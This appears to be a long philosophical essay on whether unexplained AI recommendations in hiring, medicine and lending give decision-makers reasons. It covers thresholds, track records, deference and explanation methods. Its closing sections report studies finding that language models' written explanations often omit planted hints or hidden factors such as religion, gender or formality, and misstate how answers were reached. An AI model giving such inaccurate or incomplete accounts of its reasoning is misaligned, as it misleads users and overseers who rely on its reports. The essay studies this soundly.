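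Naming one criterion may not be enough to answer a candidate who asks why others did better. Kozlovski imagines a meal-planning system that recommends a banana instead of a pear because the banana is creamy, which ignores the pear's sweetness. Similarly, if a system recommends giving an organ to one patient before another, and the doctor can say only that the first patient is younger, she has ignored every reason to favor the second.

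Sometimes even a full list of reasons doesn't determine which option is best. Kozlovski draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that reasons often make several options eligible without making any of them best. Raz's example is a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither need be better than the other, and it would be strange to insist that they are exactly equal in value. If two patients, or the third and fourth candidates on Herbert's list, compare in this way, using a tool to rank one of them first means making a choice that the reasons left open. Kozlovski thinks the doctor would then need to know what trade-off the designers built in. Otherwise she may present the result as though the facts about the patients required it.

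### Value-judgements inside a description

Value-judgements are even easier to miss in a tool that only describes, because nothing on the screen looks like advice.

Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that people who design machine-learning systems have to make trade-offs that reflect values, and applies this to tools that predict reoffending. Designers have to decide what the system should predict, how to collect and organise the data, and whether the results should meet some standard of fairness. For instance, a risk score could count every new arrest as reoffending, or only convictions. The choice matters a great deal to someone who lives where the police make many arrests, but a judge who sees only "high risk" won't know which definition the designers chose.

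Some of these choices result from carelessness. Zeiser cites a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that commercial programs for classifying faces by gender made the most mistakes with darker-skinned women, largely because of unrepresentative training data. The developers may never have decided that these mistakes mattered less. But Zeiser, following Biddle, points out that there is no neutral way to correct the data, because anyone who tries has to decide what kinds of human diversity the data should represent, and how.

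Even the word "suspicious" can contain a precise value-judgement. Imagine a program that estimates the probability *p* that a mole is cancerous and displays "suspicious" if *p* is above a fixed threshold, and suppose that doctors biopsy the moles it flags. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, which here means a needless biopsy, and C_FN the cost of a false negative, a missed cancer. If the doctor takes a biopsy, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − *p*) × C_FP, because the biopsy is needless only if there is no cancer. If she leaves the mole alone, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. A biopsy is the better choice when

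*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP,

which is the same as

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If the threshold is 0.10, C_FP is a tenth of the sum of the two costs and C_FN is nine tenths, so the program treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains the same relationship using prostate cancer. A doctor whose threshold is 10% is willing to do up to ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, accepting nine that find none.

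Other thresholds imply very different ratios:

| Threshold for a biopsy | How many times worse a missed cancer is than a needless biopsy |
|---|---|
| 2% | 49 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 |

The ratio can affect patients even if nobody has thought about it. A developer might set the threshold at 50% because "more likely than not" sounds natural. The program would then treat a missed cancer as no worse than a needless biopsy, which hardly anyone believes.

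Vickers and colleagues say that the threshold should depend on the patient and the doctor. A man with school-age children may be desperate to catch a cancer early, while an older man may have more to lose from the procedure than from waiting. They also think that a threshold of 2 or 3% would be too low for a prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis, but might be reasonable for skin cancer, where a biopsy is much safer. A dermatologist could therefore have good reason to reject a 10% threshold for moles. Suppose she would biopsy at 3% and the program puts a patient's risk at 6%. The program doesn't flag the mole, so she sends him home. She might have fully accepted the 6% estimate, but she doesn't know that the program's threshold allows a higher risk than she thinks is worth taking.

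A model for predicting significant prostate cancer shows how much can depend on the threshold. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram* compares the model with a standard rule for choosing whom to biopsy. With a threshold of 25%, the model avoided 44 biopsies and missed no more cancers than the rule did. With a threshold of 30%, it avoided 65 biopsies but missed six more cancers than the rule. The model can't determine whether avoiding the extra biopsies is worth missing the extra cancers, so whoever sets the threshold has to decide. A doctor who sees only "high risk" or "low risk" won't know that this decision was made.

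The ratio also depends on what the flag is for. If the developers of the mole program meant "suspicious" to prompt a second look by a specialist, a false alarm would do little harm and a low threshold would make sense. A doctor who treated the same word as a reason to cut would then be using a threshold the developers chose for a milder step. The calculation also works only if the probabilities are about right. As Vickers and colleagues point out, dividing every predicted risk by ten would leave the patients ranked in the same order, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would be told it was 4% and would probably decline the biopsy.

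Suppose the program flags a mole and the patient asks why he needs a biopsy when most moles are harmless. If the doctor can see that his risk is 12%, she can tell him so, explain that she considers a missed cancer far worse than a small scar, and ask whether he agrees. If she sees only "suspicious", she can say that a biopsy is a sensible precaution, but she can't defend the nine-to-one ratio she is unknowingly applying. Like Herbert, she knows what she is doing under one description but not under another. Showing her the percentage would let her make this judgement herself, though not the earlier ones that went into the percentage.

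## Is it enough to say that the tool is usually right?

Herbert, a manager, wanted April on his shortlist until a hiring tool left her off it. He can't tell her what was wrong with her application, but he might be able to tell her that the tool is better than he is at choosing managers, and that he would have been foolish to ignore it. If that is true, he had a reason for what he did.

The tool's good record is a reason about the tool, meaning a fact about the tool that supports following its recommendation. April's work experience abroad is a reason about the case, meaning a fact about the person Herbert is deciding on. Her experience counts in her favour whatever the tool recommends. The tool's record counts against her only because the tool recommended dropping her, and it would have counted just as strongly for her if her name had been on the list. The record is evidence that there is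 some good reason for dropping April, but it doesn't show what that reason is.

### What a track record can settle

How much weight the record deserves depends on how often the tool is right when Herbert is wrong. Suppose he only has to keep April or drop her, and that candidates who get this far are as likely to be worth keeping as not. Herbert has been right about 70% of them and the tool about 85%, and each is as good at recognising people to keep as people to drop. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so Herbert is no more likely to go wrong on the candidates that the tool gets wrong. Multiplying the rates shows how often each combination occurs:

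| | Herbert right (70%) | Herbert wrong (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right (85%) | 59.5% | 25.5% |
| Tool wrong (15%) | 10.5% | 4.5% |

Herbert and the tool disagree about 36% of candidates (25.5% + 10.5%). The tool is right in 25.5 of those 36, or about 71%. In general, if the tool is right with probability *t* and Herbert with probability *h*, the tool's share of their disagreements is

*t*(1 − *h*) / [*t*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *t*)],

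which is more than half whenever *t* is greater than *h*. So if Herbert knows nothing else that would help, he should bet on the tool. Overruling it whenever he feels strongly about a candidate won't improve his results, unless he has a better record than the tool in the cases he feels strongly about.

Real errors are seldom independent. If the developers trained the tool on the decisions of managers like Herbert, it will repeat some of his mistakes. Suppose this raises the share of candidates that both judge correctly from 59.5% to 65%. The tool alone is then right on 20% and Herbert alone on 5%, so the tool is right in 80% of their disagreements. But when they agree, they are right 87% of the time instead of 93%. The results also depend on how many candidates are worth keeping. If only three in ten are, and the errors are independent, the tool is right about 85% of the time when it recommends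 dropping someone Herbert wants to keep, because most of the candidates should be dropped anyway.

If Herbert and the tool have equally good records, each is right in half of their disagreements. Baum and colleagues point out that Herbert's choice between his own judgment and the tool's is then as arbitrary as it was before he looked at the records.

Herbert could still decide by weighing how bad each mistake would be, and he should consider that even when the records differ. With the original figures, there is a 29% chance that April is worth keeping. If losing a good manager is more than about 2.4 times as bad as wasting an interview, he should keep her in the running even though the tool is probably right. Similarly, a biopsy can be worthwhile even when cancer is unlikely. A track record can settle what to do only for someone who has decided how much each kind of mistake matters.

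### Whose record counts

The tool's overall record may be the wrong one to use for April. Suppose the tool is right for only 60% of candidates like her, and Herbert for 70%. Then the tool alone is right in 18% of cases (0.60 × 0.30) and Herbert alone in 28% (0.40 × 0.70). The tool is therefore right in 18 of every 46 disagreements, or about 39%, so Herbert should back his own judgement. The watchdog that accredited the tool could still have reported an 85% record in good faith. If one candidate in ten is like April, the tool would reach that figure by being right for about 88% of the others.

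But it isn't obvious who counts as "like April". She is a Black woman, a Yale graduate and an applicant for a senior post, and the tool's accuracy may differ for each of these groups. A narrower group resembles her more closely but includes fewer people. Suppose the company has followed up twenty candidates who share all these features and found that the tool was right about twelve. That is 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anything from under 40% to about 80%. Herbert still wouldn't know whether the tool judges such candidates better than he does, and his own 70% may not hold for them either.

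Sometimes the relevant group is one that no user would think of. Babushkina (2025), in *AI, decisions, and the reasons to believe*, imagines someone deciding whether to adopt an animal she can't see. A neural network with a high reported success rate classifies a photograph of the animal as a dog. But all the wolves in the training pictures had snow behind them, and the network uses the snow to tell wolves from dogs. Its high success rate is therefore of very little use to her if the animal is a wolf standing on grass.

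Babushkina argues that anyone who decides with an AI tool is obliged to judge whether its output is a good reason, and she doubts that the network's output is a good reason to believe the animal is a dog. In her view, even a correct belief formed this way is correct largely by luck. She thinks people should check such outputs by some other method or accept that they are taking a moral risk.

This is too general. If someone had tested a network on photographs from all sorts of places and it was right 95% of the time, a person who believed its answer would not be right merely by luck. But the example shows that a user may need to know what a tool responds to before she can tell which record applies to her case. This is a problem for the view that a good record can make up for opacity, because opacity also makes the record harder to interpret.

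Suppose the 71% figure does hold for candidates like April, and Herbert tells her that the tool is right about seven times in ten when it disagrees with him. That would still be an odd answer to give her. Her case might be one of the three in ten where the tool is wrong, but she can't argue that it is, because Herbert hasn't said anything about her that she could correct. He could give the same answer to everyone else he dropped on the tool's advice. The figure is a much better answer to his employer, who wants good managers on average and would want him to follow the better adviser.

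### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The best argument that a good record is enough comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors were right to use both, because patients got better. But treatments based on plausible theories have sometimes done harm. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the disease from coming back, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

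*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes the philosopher Alex John London's 2019 argument for putting accuracy before explainability. Doctors often can't explain why their own treatments work, so London sees no reason to hold AI to a higher standard. Where doctors know little about causes, choosing a less accurate system because they can explain it means some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have tests they don't need.

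The history of medicine supports using treatments that nobody can explain more than it supports following advice that nobody can explain. A doctor who prescribes lithium doesn't know how it works, but she knows what it has done for other patients with the same illness and what side effects they had, and she can compare it with other drugs. If she knows only that a program recommends lithium and is usually right, she knows none of this about the drug. If a trial showed that patients live longer when their doctors follow the program, she could give that as a reason for following it.

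Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend computational reliabilism, the theory that people are justified in believing an AI system's results if the system is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is "dose-AI", an imaginary program that calculates doses of chemotherapy. If it is reliable, hospital staff are justified in believing that a dose is right even though none of them could follow the calculation. Durán and Jongsma don't think that explanations could replace reliability, because somebody would also have to trust the output of a second program that described how dose-AI works.

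Reliability in their sense requires more than a good score on one test. Developers should compare the program's results with known solutions and experimental data, and check that the results aren't a product of some quirk in the model. The program's track record and the judgement of experts also matter. Buijsman illustrates the need for experts with a program that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a technical test, but experts know that the shape of a face is no guide to criminality, so the program would not count as reliable.

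Durán and Jongsma also say that reliability justifies believing a result but not yet acting on it. Suppose an algorithm detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Out of caution, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. They all believe the algorithm, but they still have to decide which risk to take with this baby. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, worry more about opacity than Durán and Jongsma do, but they welcome this limit on what reliability justifies.

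Belief is easy to separate from action when a tool only predicts sepsis. If it recommends antibiotics, its output already includes a choice between the risks of treating and not treating. A doctor who follows the recommendation because the tool is reliable skips the deliberation that Durán and Jongsma want her to do.

### When it makes sense to defer

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer rests on the normal justification thesis, which *The Service Conception* also sets out. Roughly, one person has authority over another if the other would conform better to the reasons that already apply to him by following her directives than by relying on his own judgement. The thesis is about authorities such as governments, but the same test suits advisers. If the tool is right about 85% of candidates in general and 60% of candidates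 like April, Herbert would do better to defer to it about most people but not about her.

Raz also holds that an authority's directive should reflect the reasons that apply to the person who receives it, and that it replaces his own weighing of those reasons rather than adding one more. This is sensible advice for Herbert, because if the tool has already taken April's Yale degree into account, he would count it twice by weighing it against the recommendation. But if the tool has no record that April has bought a house nearby, the recommendation doesn't replace that reason for keeping her, and he should consider it separately. To follow Raz's advice, Herbert has to know which facts the tool used.

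Raz adds that on some matters it is better for people to decide for themselves than to get the answer right. Most people would rather choose their own spouse than have an expert do it, even if the expert would choose better. Herbert's choice of a manager is hardly such a matter, since he makes it for his company. A patient's choice between comfort and a few more months of life is much closer to one, and a doctor who defers to a tool may be letting it make a decision that belongs to her patient.

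Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that helping people comply better with their reasons is the wrong kind of reason for having authority over them. An investor who ignores a brilliant adviser may be unwise, but the adviser has no right to his obedience. This objection doesn't undermine Herbert's reason for trusting the tool, since nobody thinks he owes it obedience. But the tool's accuracy doesn't give April a duty to accept the result without question. Herbert may have been sensible to defer to the tool and still owe her an account of the decision.

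### Whether anyone stands behind the output

If a colleague had told Herbert to drop April, he could have asked the colleague why, and blamed her if the advice was careless. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that we can do neither with a machine, and that this affects whether the machine's output is a reason at all.

Sparrow and Flenady start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something is an action for which the speaker is responsible. The speaker commits herself to defending the claim, and to accepting and acting on what follows from it. Brandom gives the example of a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to leave. The child can't really mean it, because he doesn't grasp what the claim commits him to. Since most philosophers agree that machines can't be morally responsible for what they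 do, Sparrow and Flenady conclude that machines can't assert anything. They argue that a machine's outputs are therefore not testimony, and provide no reason for belief or action unless a human vouches for them.

One reply is that an instrument can provide evidence even though it cannot vouch for anything. Parents are right, for example, to call a doctor when a thermometer shows a high fever. Brandom accepts something similar about a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" in front of red things. If the parrot reliably squawks this only when something red is present, anyone who hears it can infer that something red is there. Sparrow and Flenady compare AI outputs to these squawks. They allow that a person can watch a machine over time and conclude that its outputs track something real, and they insist only that she is then responsible for that conclusion. They also grant that a history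 of reliability may be enough justification, without a full explanation, if her peers trust her judgement.

After these concessions, the argument no longer shows that an unexplained recommendation is worthless as evidence, but it does clarify what Herbert has to say when he relies on one. Sparrow and Flenady borrow a distinction from the philosopher John McDowell between justification and exculpation. Someone who says only "the machine said so" is trying to excuse himself, while someone who gives reasons for trusting the machine has started to justify his claim. Herbert would have a real defence of his decision to rely on the tool if he could say who tested it, on which candidates, and with what results.

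A bare output also supports fewer conclusions than a colleague's opinion. If a colleague tells Herbert that April would leave too soon, he can infer that a promise to stay would help her case, or that she might be ideal for a two-year project. If April's name is missing from a reliable list, he can infer only that she probably isn't one of the best three.

### Taking advice about what matters

It is normal to learn from a friend that animals can suffer, but it seems odder to ask her whether eating them is wrong and accept her answer without further thought. Philosophers call this moral deference, and *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) surveys the debate about what, if anything, is wrong with it.

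Hills thinks deference can give people moral knowledge but not moral understanding. In her account, understanding why something is right or wrong consists of six abilities. Someone who understands can follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, work out the conclusion from the reasons, and work out the reasons from the conclusion. She can also do the last two in similar cases. People mostly develop these abilities through practice, as they do when learning to ride a bicycle. Hills also thinks understanding matters for what she calls morally worthy action, which is doing the right thing for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

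Other philosophers are more relaxed about deference. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blog post, accepts that deference yields knowledge at best, but argues that deference can be less than ideal without being bad. Hills discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it. Jones thinks Peter should believe women who tell him that someone is sexist, even when he can't see why. Hills agrees that people with poor judgement may do better to defer.

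Herbert might be in Peter's position. If he knows that he undervalues people whose careers don't resemble his own, he may do well to adopt a standard from people who judge more fairly. But Peter knows whose judgement he is accepting and what it is about. Herbert has only a list of names, so he can't tell whether he is deferring to better information about April or to some developer's preference for employees who stay a long time. The list also won't make him any better at judging the next candidate. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce understanding when it is cooperative instead of deferential. Herbert might gain such understanding from a colleague who talked through April's application with him, but he can't gain it from a bare ranking.

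Not every value-judgement is a moral one. How to weigh experience against potential is mostly for the company to decide, and Herbert can defer to his boss on it. It is more serious to defer to someone else on how much suffering an extra month of life is worth, or on how likely a defendant must be to reoffend before a judge keeps him in jail.

Most recommendations combine facts and values, and a good record doesn't by itself justify accepting both, because whoever measures the record has to decide what counts as a correct recommendation. Suppose an auditor checks a hundred of the tool's past verdicts on candidates. She finds that 85 were correct if a good manager is one who stays for at least three years, but only 60 if a good manager is one whose team does excellent work. Collecting more data about the tool won't settle which kind of manager Herbert should want. If he is right 70% of the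 time by either standard, he should defer to the tool if he wants someone who will stay, and trust his own judgment if he wants someone whose team will do excellent work.

Herbert can therefore defer to the recommendation as a whole only if he accepts the standard behind the record. He might do so knowingly, because the company has told him to hire people who will stay. Otherwise he would do better to ask the tool to estimate how long April will stay and decide for himself how much that matters. Durán and Jongsma suggest something similar for patients who care more about avoiding suffering than about living as long as possible. They want medical AI to offer a range of suitable treatments, with their risks and side effects, instead of only the one it ranks as most effective. They blame the threat to patients' autonomy on the lack of choice, not on opacity. This seems right as long as the estimates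 are accurate, since a patient can choose between two treatments without knowing how a program estimated his chances with each.

### Whether accurate tools lead to accurate decisions

The 71% figure depends on Herbert following the tool whenever the two disagree. Buijsman argues that people often don't use accurate tools well, so a tool's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the final decisions. He concludes that even someone who cares only about outcomes should usually want AI systems to be explainable.

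Some people ignore good advice from AI tools. Buijsman describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They could change their answers after seeing the output of an AI system that was right 86% of the time. Their accuracy was 55.5% without the system and 53.9% with it, because participants who disagreed with it kept their own answer 72% of the time. If their errors were independent of the system's, the system would have been right in about 83% of those disagreements.

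People don't seem to adjust their reliance on a tool much when they're told how accurate it is. Yin and colleagues told some participants that a model was 95% accurate and others that it was 60% accurate. The first group agreed with the model 81% of the time, and the second agreed with it 75% of the time.

Other people rely on a tool too much. Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate. They also spent less time on the task, apparently because they trusted the better system to do the work.

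The evidence that explanations would solve these problems is mixed. Buijsman admits that common types of explanation have made little difference in experiments, and suggests this is because they didn't help people understand the systems. In a more encouraging study by Spatola, participants solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those who got bare answers relied on it more, and kept relying on it just as much when its accuracy fell.

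Buijsman also argues that explanations help people correct mistakes. People can't challenge reasoning that nobody can describe, and developers who don't know why a system made an error will find it harder to prevent the next one. A more accurate system could therefore lead to worse decisions over several years if nobody can explain its errors. This is plausible, but Buijsman offers less evidence for it than for his claims about reliance, and he concedes that developers often can't make a targeted repair even when they know the cause of an error.

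*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* points out that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate ones that they can't understand. If they ignore the more accurate system, patients don't benefit from its accuracy.

Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system produces better results despite these problems, there is no outcome-based argument for replacing it with a less accurate process that people can explain. But anyone who defends an opaque system this way needs evidence of how well people decide when they use it. Herbert's company would need to compare how well its managers choose with the tool to how well they chose before they had it.

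Some organisations use an opaque tool without asking anyone to decide whether to follow or overrule it. Buijsman gives the example of a health insurance company that automatically pays claims if an AI system scores them highly enough. An employee assesses the remaining claims without AI. The system's good record is all the company needs to justify the automatic payments, since people don't demand reasons for getting their money. If the employee rejects a claim, she can explain why, because she assessed it herself.

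Breast cancer screening can work in a similar way. In a Swedish study, a radiologist and an AI system examined each scan independently, and the patient had further tests if either of them flagged it, so nobody had to decide which to believe. Herbert could copy this by interviewing every candidate that either he or the tool favours, although he would still have to choose whom to hire.

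## Can explanations or adjustable settings supply the missing reasons?

Herbert knows that the hiring tool left April off its list, but he doesn't know what counted against her. Explanation methods are meant to help him find out, either by replacing the tool with one whose workings he can read or by adding an account of how it got its result. Tools built on language models can also write out reasons for their results in English. Herbert could instead use a tool that lets him decide how much each criterion counts, or one that gives him evidence about April without making a recommendation. He would learn something from any of these, but not always a reason he could offer April.

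### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should avoid black boxes and use models that are simple enough to understand from the start. *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) describes such a model for an imaginary law school. The model multiplies an applicant's college grade average and admission test score by fixed weights, adds the results to predict her law school grade average, and admits her if the prediction is at least 3.7. A rejected applicant who can see the weights can work out whether to retake the test or improve her grades, and how much higher her score or grades would need to be.

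A readable model gives its user the criteria and the weights, which is most of what Susan, the recruiter, was missing, but it doesn't give her a reason for choosing them. Somebody at the law school decided that good grades are what matters in a student, and the formula makes that decision easy to see but doesn't justify it. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, imagine a simple, public formula for allocating donated organs. Its criteria are all sensible except one, which lowers a patient's chances if he drives a red sports car, so patients who understood the formula perfectly would trust it less.

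Readable models can also be less accurate. On Babic and Cohen's invented data about 150 applicants, the simple model makes nine mistakes and a small neural network makes six. The school might reasonably accept three extra mistakes so that it can tell applicants how it judges them. But a hospital that wants help with X-rays may not have this choice, because readable models work best with a few meaningful quantities, such as grades or years of experience. Babic and colleagues point out that for images and text, a simple model that performs as well as a complex one can be very hard to find and may not exist.

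### Explanations added afterwards

If the tool has to stay opaque, a second program can try to explain its outputs. One of the best known is LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. To explain April's score, LIME would make many altered copies of her application, perhaps with a year less experience or a different degree, and run each copy through the tool. It would then fit a simple formula to the results. In symbols, if *f* is the tool and *x* is April's application, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

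L(*f*, *g*, π_x) + Ω(*g*).

L measures how far *g*'s outputs differ from the tool's, π_x gives more weight to copies that are more like April's application, and Ω penalizes complexity. How to measure each of these isn't determined mathematically, so someone has to choose, and different choices can produce different explanations of the same score.

The formula might show that each extra year April had spent in her previous jobs would have raised her score by two points. That would be roughly true for candidates like her but could be quite wrong for others, because a straight line can approximate a curve only over a short distance. Babic and Cohen show this with the law school's neural network. A straight line that fits typical applicants suggests that someone with an excellent test score of 175 needs a grade average of about 3.0, but the network would require about 3.4.

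SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, divides a score among the features that produced it. It uses a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing out the gains of people who work together. Suppose a tool gives a candidate 40 points before it has any information about her. With her experience alone it gives her 60, with her college alone 50, and with both 80. How much experience adds depends on whether the tool already has her college, so the method takes the average over both orders:

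| Order of the information | Experience adds | College adds |
|---|---|---|
| Experience first | 20 (from 40 to 60) | 20 (from 60 to 80) |
| College first | 30 (from 50 to 80) | 10 (from 40 to 50) |
| Average | 25 | 15 |

The two contributions add up to 40 points, the difference between the candidate's score and the baseline. Ten features can be ordered in more than three million ways, so SHAP estimates the averages instead of working through every order.

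These averages are easy to misread. If the candidate had the same experience but had not gone to that college, she would have scored 60, which is 20 points fewer, not the 15 that the average assigns to college. Experience and college are worth ten points more together than they are separately, and Shapley's method splits this bonus equally between them. A rival with the same experience would therefore get the wrong answer if he used the average to work out how many points he lost by not going to a good college.

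The figures show what moved the score, but not whether college should count. A good college might mean that the candidate had excellent teachers, or only that her parents could afford the fees, and it would contribute 15 points either way. Herbert can now defend counting college if he thinks it is a fair sign of ability, or discount those points if he doesn't. The explanation is useful because it shows him which question to ask, but he still has to answer it.

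A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the result, such as "With two more years of experience, you would have been on the list." This is close to what rejected candidates want to know, and it gives them something to aim for. But Baum and colleagues point out that it can leave unclear why a fact mattered. In their story about the bribe that got April into Yale, Herbert might learn that the tool would have recommended her if her mother hadn't paid it. He still couldn't tell whether the bribe counted against April's character or only meant that her degree didn't count in her favour, and he might agree with one judgement and reject the other.

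Counterfactuals are also misleading when there is more than one sufficient reason for a refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines this problem in language models' explanations of denied requests. Suppose a bank refuses everyone with a low income and everyone with a short loan history, and an applicant has both. If the bank mentions only her income, its explanation is true, but she could double her income and still be refused for her short loan history. A useful explanation would have to include both reasons.

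For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the areas that most affected the output. Ghassemi and colleagues, whom Zeiser cites, object that the map doesn't show whether it was reasonable to rely on those areas, which is what a doctor needs to know. If the map highlights the edge of a mole, she may assume that the program responded to an irregular outline, but an unusual colour at the edge could have produced the same map, so she has supplied the reason herself. Heat maps are better at exposing bad reasons than at providing good ones. If the map highlights a pen mark on the skin next to the mole, for example, she can be fairly sure that something is wrong.

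### Tools that state their reasons

Baum and colleagues argue that users need explanations to be responsible for their decisions. They propose that a tool should give more than scores and colours, stating which considerations it relied on, whether each one counted for or against the recommendation, and how strongly. It should also state whether any consideration cancelled or weakened another, as the bribe did with Yale. The user would see the most important considerations first and could ask for the rest. If the tool listed April's frequent job changes as a strong reason against her, for example, Herbert could tell whether he disagreed with its account of her history or only with the weight it gave that history.

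Baum and colleagues propose that tools report the considerations that actually influenced the output, even false or irrelevant ones. They rule out considerations that sound good but played no part, because Herbert can't find the tool's mistakes if its explanation contains sensible considerations instead of the real ones.

Baum and colleagues admit that such explanations may be hard to get. A system might have learned its task without anything like reasoning from considerations, much as people recognise a face without being able to say how. It might have such a process, but spread over so many artificial neurons that nobody can find it. Or the process might be too complicated for people to follow, or use concepts they don't have. They reply that people's explanations of their own actions also simplify what happens in their brains. They suggest building a simpler system that makes nearly the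 same recommendations in similar cases and reading the reasons off that, with LIME as a starting point. They leave to further research how many reasons a user can cope with and how best to show the strength of each.

Babic and Cohen think that approximations of this kind are rationalisations. They compare them to a court clerk's answer to a prisoner who asks why the judge denied him parole. The clerk doesn't know, so he looks through the morning's decisions and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high school diploma in prison. He tells the prisoner that he was denied parole because he had no diploma. But if everyone who got parole had also been wearing a blue T-shirt, the decisions would fit that explanation equally well. Babic and Cohen call the clerk's answer insincere. A lawyer who believed it might waste months challenging the judge's use of diplomas.

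This comparison is too harsh on LIME, which runs new cases through the tool, whereas the clerk looks only at decisions the judge has already made. It's as if the clerk could bring the same prisoner back with a diploma, and then in a different T-shirt, to see whether the judge changed her mind. That test would rule out a pattern that was only a coincidence. Babic and Cohen also object that two applicants can get explanations that conflict if each is read as the school's general rule. But the school may have turned them down for different reasons, and an explanation that applies only to cases like one applicant's doesn't have to fit the other. The school is being insincere if it presents such an explanation as the rule it applied to everybody.

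The criticism does reveal a problem for Baum and colleagues, though. By altering April's application, LIME can show that her short jobs lowered her score. It can't show whether the tool treated them as a sign that she would leave soon or as a sign that previous employers had been glad to lose her. These are different reasons, and April would reply to them differently. Whoever writes "likely to leave" next to the number has added an interpretation. Babic and colleagues conclude that methods such as LIME and SHAP provide, at most, considerations that could support a decision, whether or not they produced it. (They now think that such considerations can be enough to justify using a tool, which is a separate question.)

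### When a language model writes the reasons

A language model can write the kind of paragraph that Baum and colleagues want. If Herbert asks one to assess April's application, it may write that her grades are excellent but that she has changed jobs too often for a senior post. Many models also write out a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used this technique treated it as a way of understanding the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so.

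Barez and colleagues argue that this trust is premature. In their view, written reasoning is faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they include everything relevant that affected the answer. They describe research that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. The model combined stored patterns, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, with other calculations. When someone asked how it had got the answer, it gave the method taught in schools, carrying the one. That method would have produced the same correct answer, but the model hadn't used it.

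*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives a reason to expect such mismatches. A model produces an explanation the way it produces any other text, without access to a record of how it reached its answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer from the one the model would have given without it.

Researchers often test a model's written reasoning by planting hints. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

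Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test with twelve models that anyone can download or adapt, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The models acknowledged the hints in between 39.7% and 89.9% of these cases, and how a model was trained mattered more than its size. They acknowledged hints that played on their tendency to agree with people 53.9% of the time, a lower rate than for most other kinds. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working but only about 28.6% of their final answers, which are probably all that a busy manager like Herbert will read.

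These percentages are rough. When Young classified the same cases in three ways, the overall rate varied by almost 13 percentage points. A model that doesn't mention a hint may also have given a true but incomplete account, since it could have relied on both the hint and its own calculation. But the consideration it left out can be the one Herbert needed to know about.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, which are closer to Herbert's situation than exam questions with planted hints. They compared the models' decisions on pairs of applications that differed in a single respect, such as the applicant's name or how formally she wrote. They then looked for factors that shifted decisions across hundreds or thousands of pairs but that the models gave as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where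 the decision changed.

Every model had at least one such factor. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women, usually without giving gender as a reason. Two models approved loans more often if the application was in formal English. Most of the effects were between two and six percentage points, so the great majority of decisions would have been the same anyway. But these are averages, and nobody can tell from the written reasons which applicants were affected.

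Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications with identical finances, one stating that the applicant belonged to a majority religion and the other to a minority one. It rejected the first, saying that the applicant had too much debt for his income, and approved the second, saying that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same level of debt. The debt may well have mattered in both decisions, but it can't explain why they differed, because it was the same for both applicants. A single pair could differ by chance, but over 2,500 applications the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

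Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any factor that shifts decisions and accept that some of these factors may be legitimate. They also acknowledge that their altered applications may sometimes have changed more than they intended. The models they tested date from 2025, so newer ones may do better or worse. Asking a model about its principles is no more reliable than reading the reasons it gives. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), older models replied that gender should not influence immigration decisions, but slightly favoured women when they had to choose between applicants.

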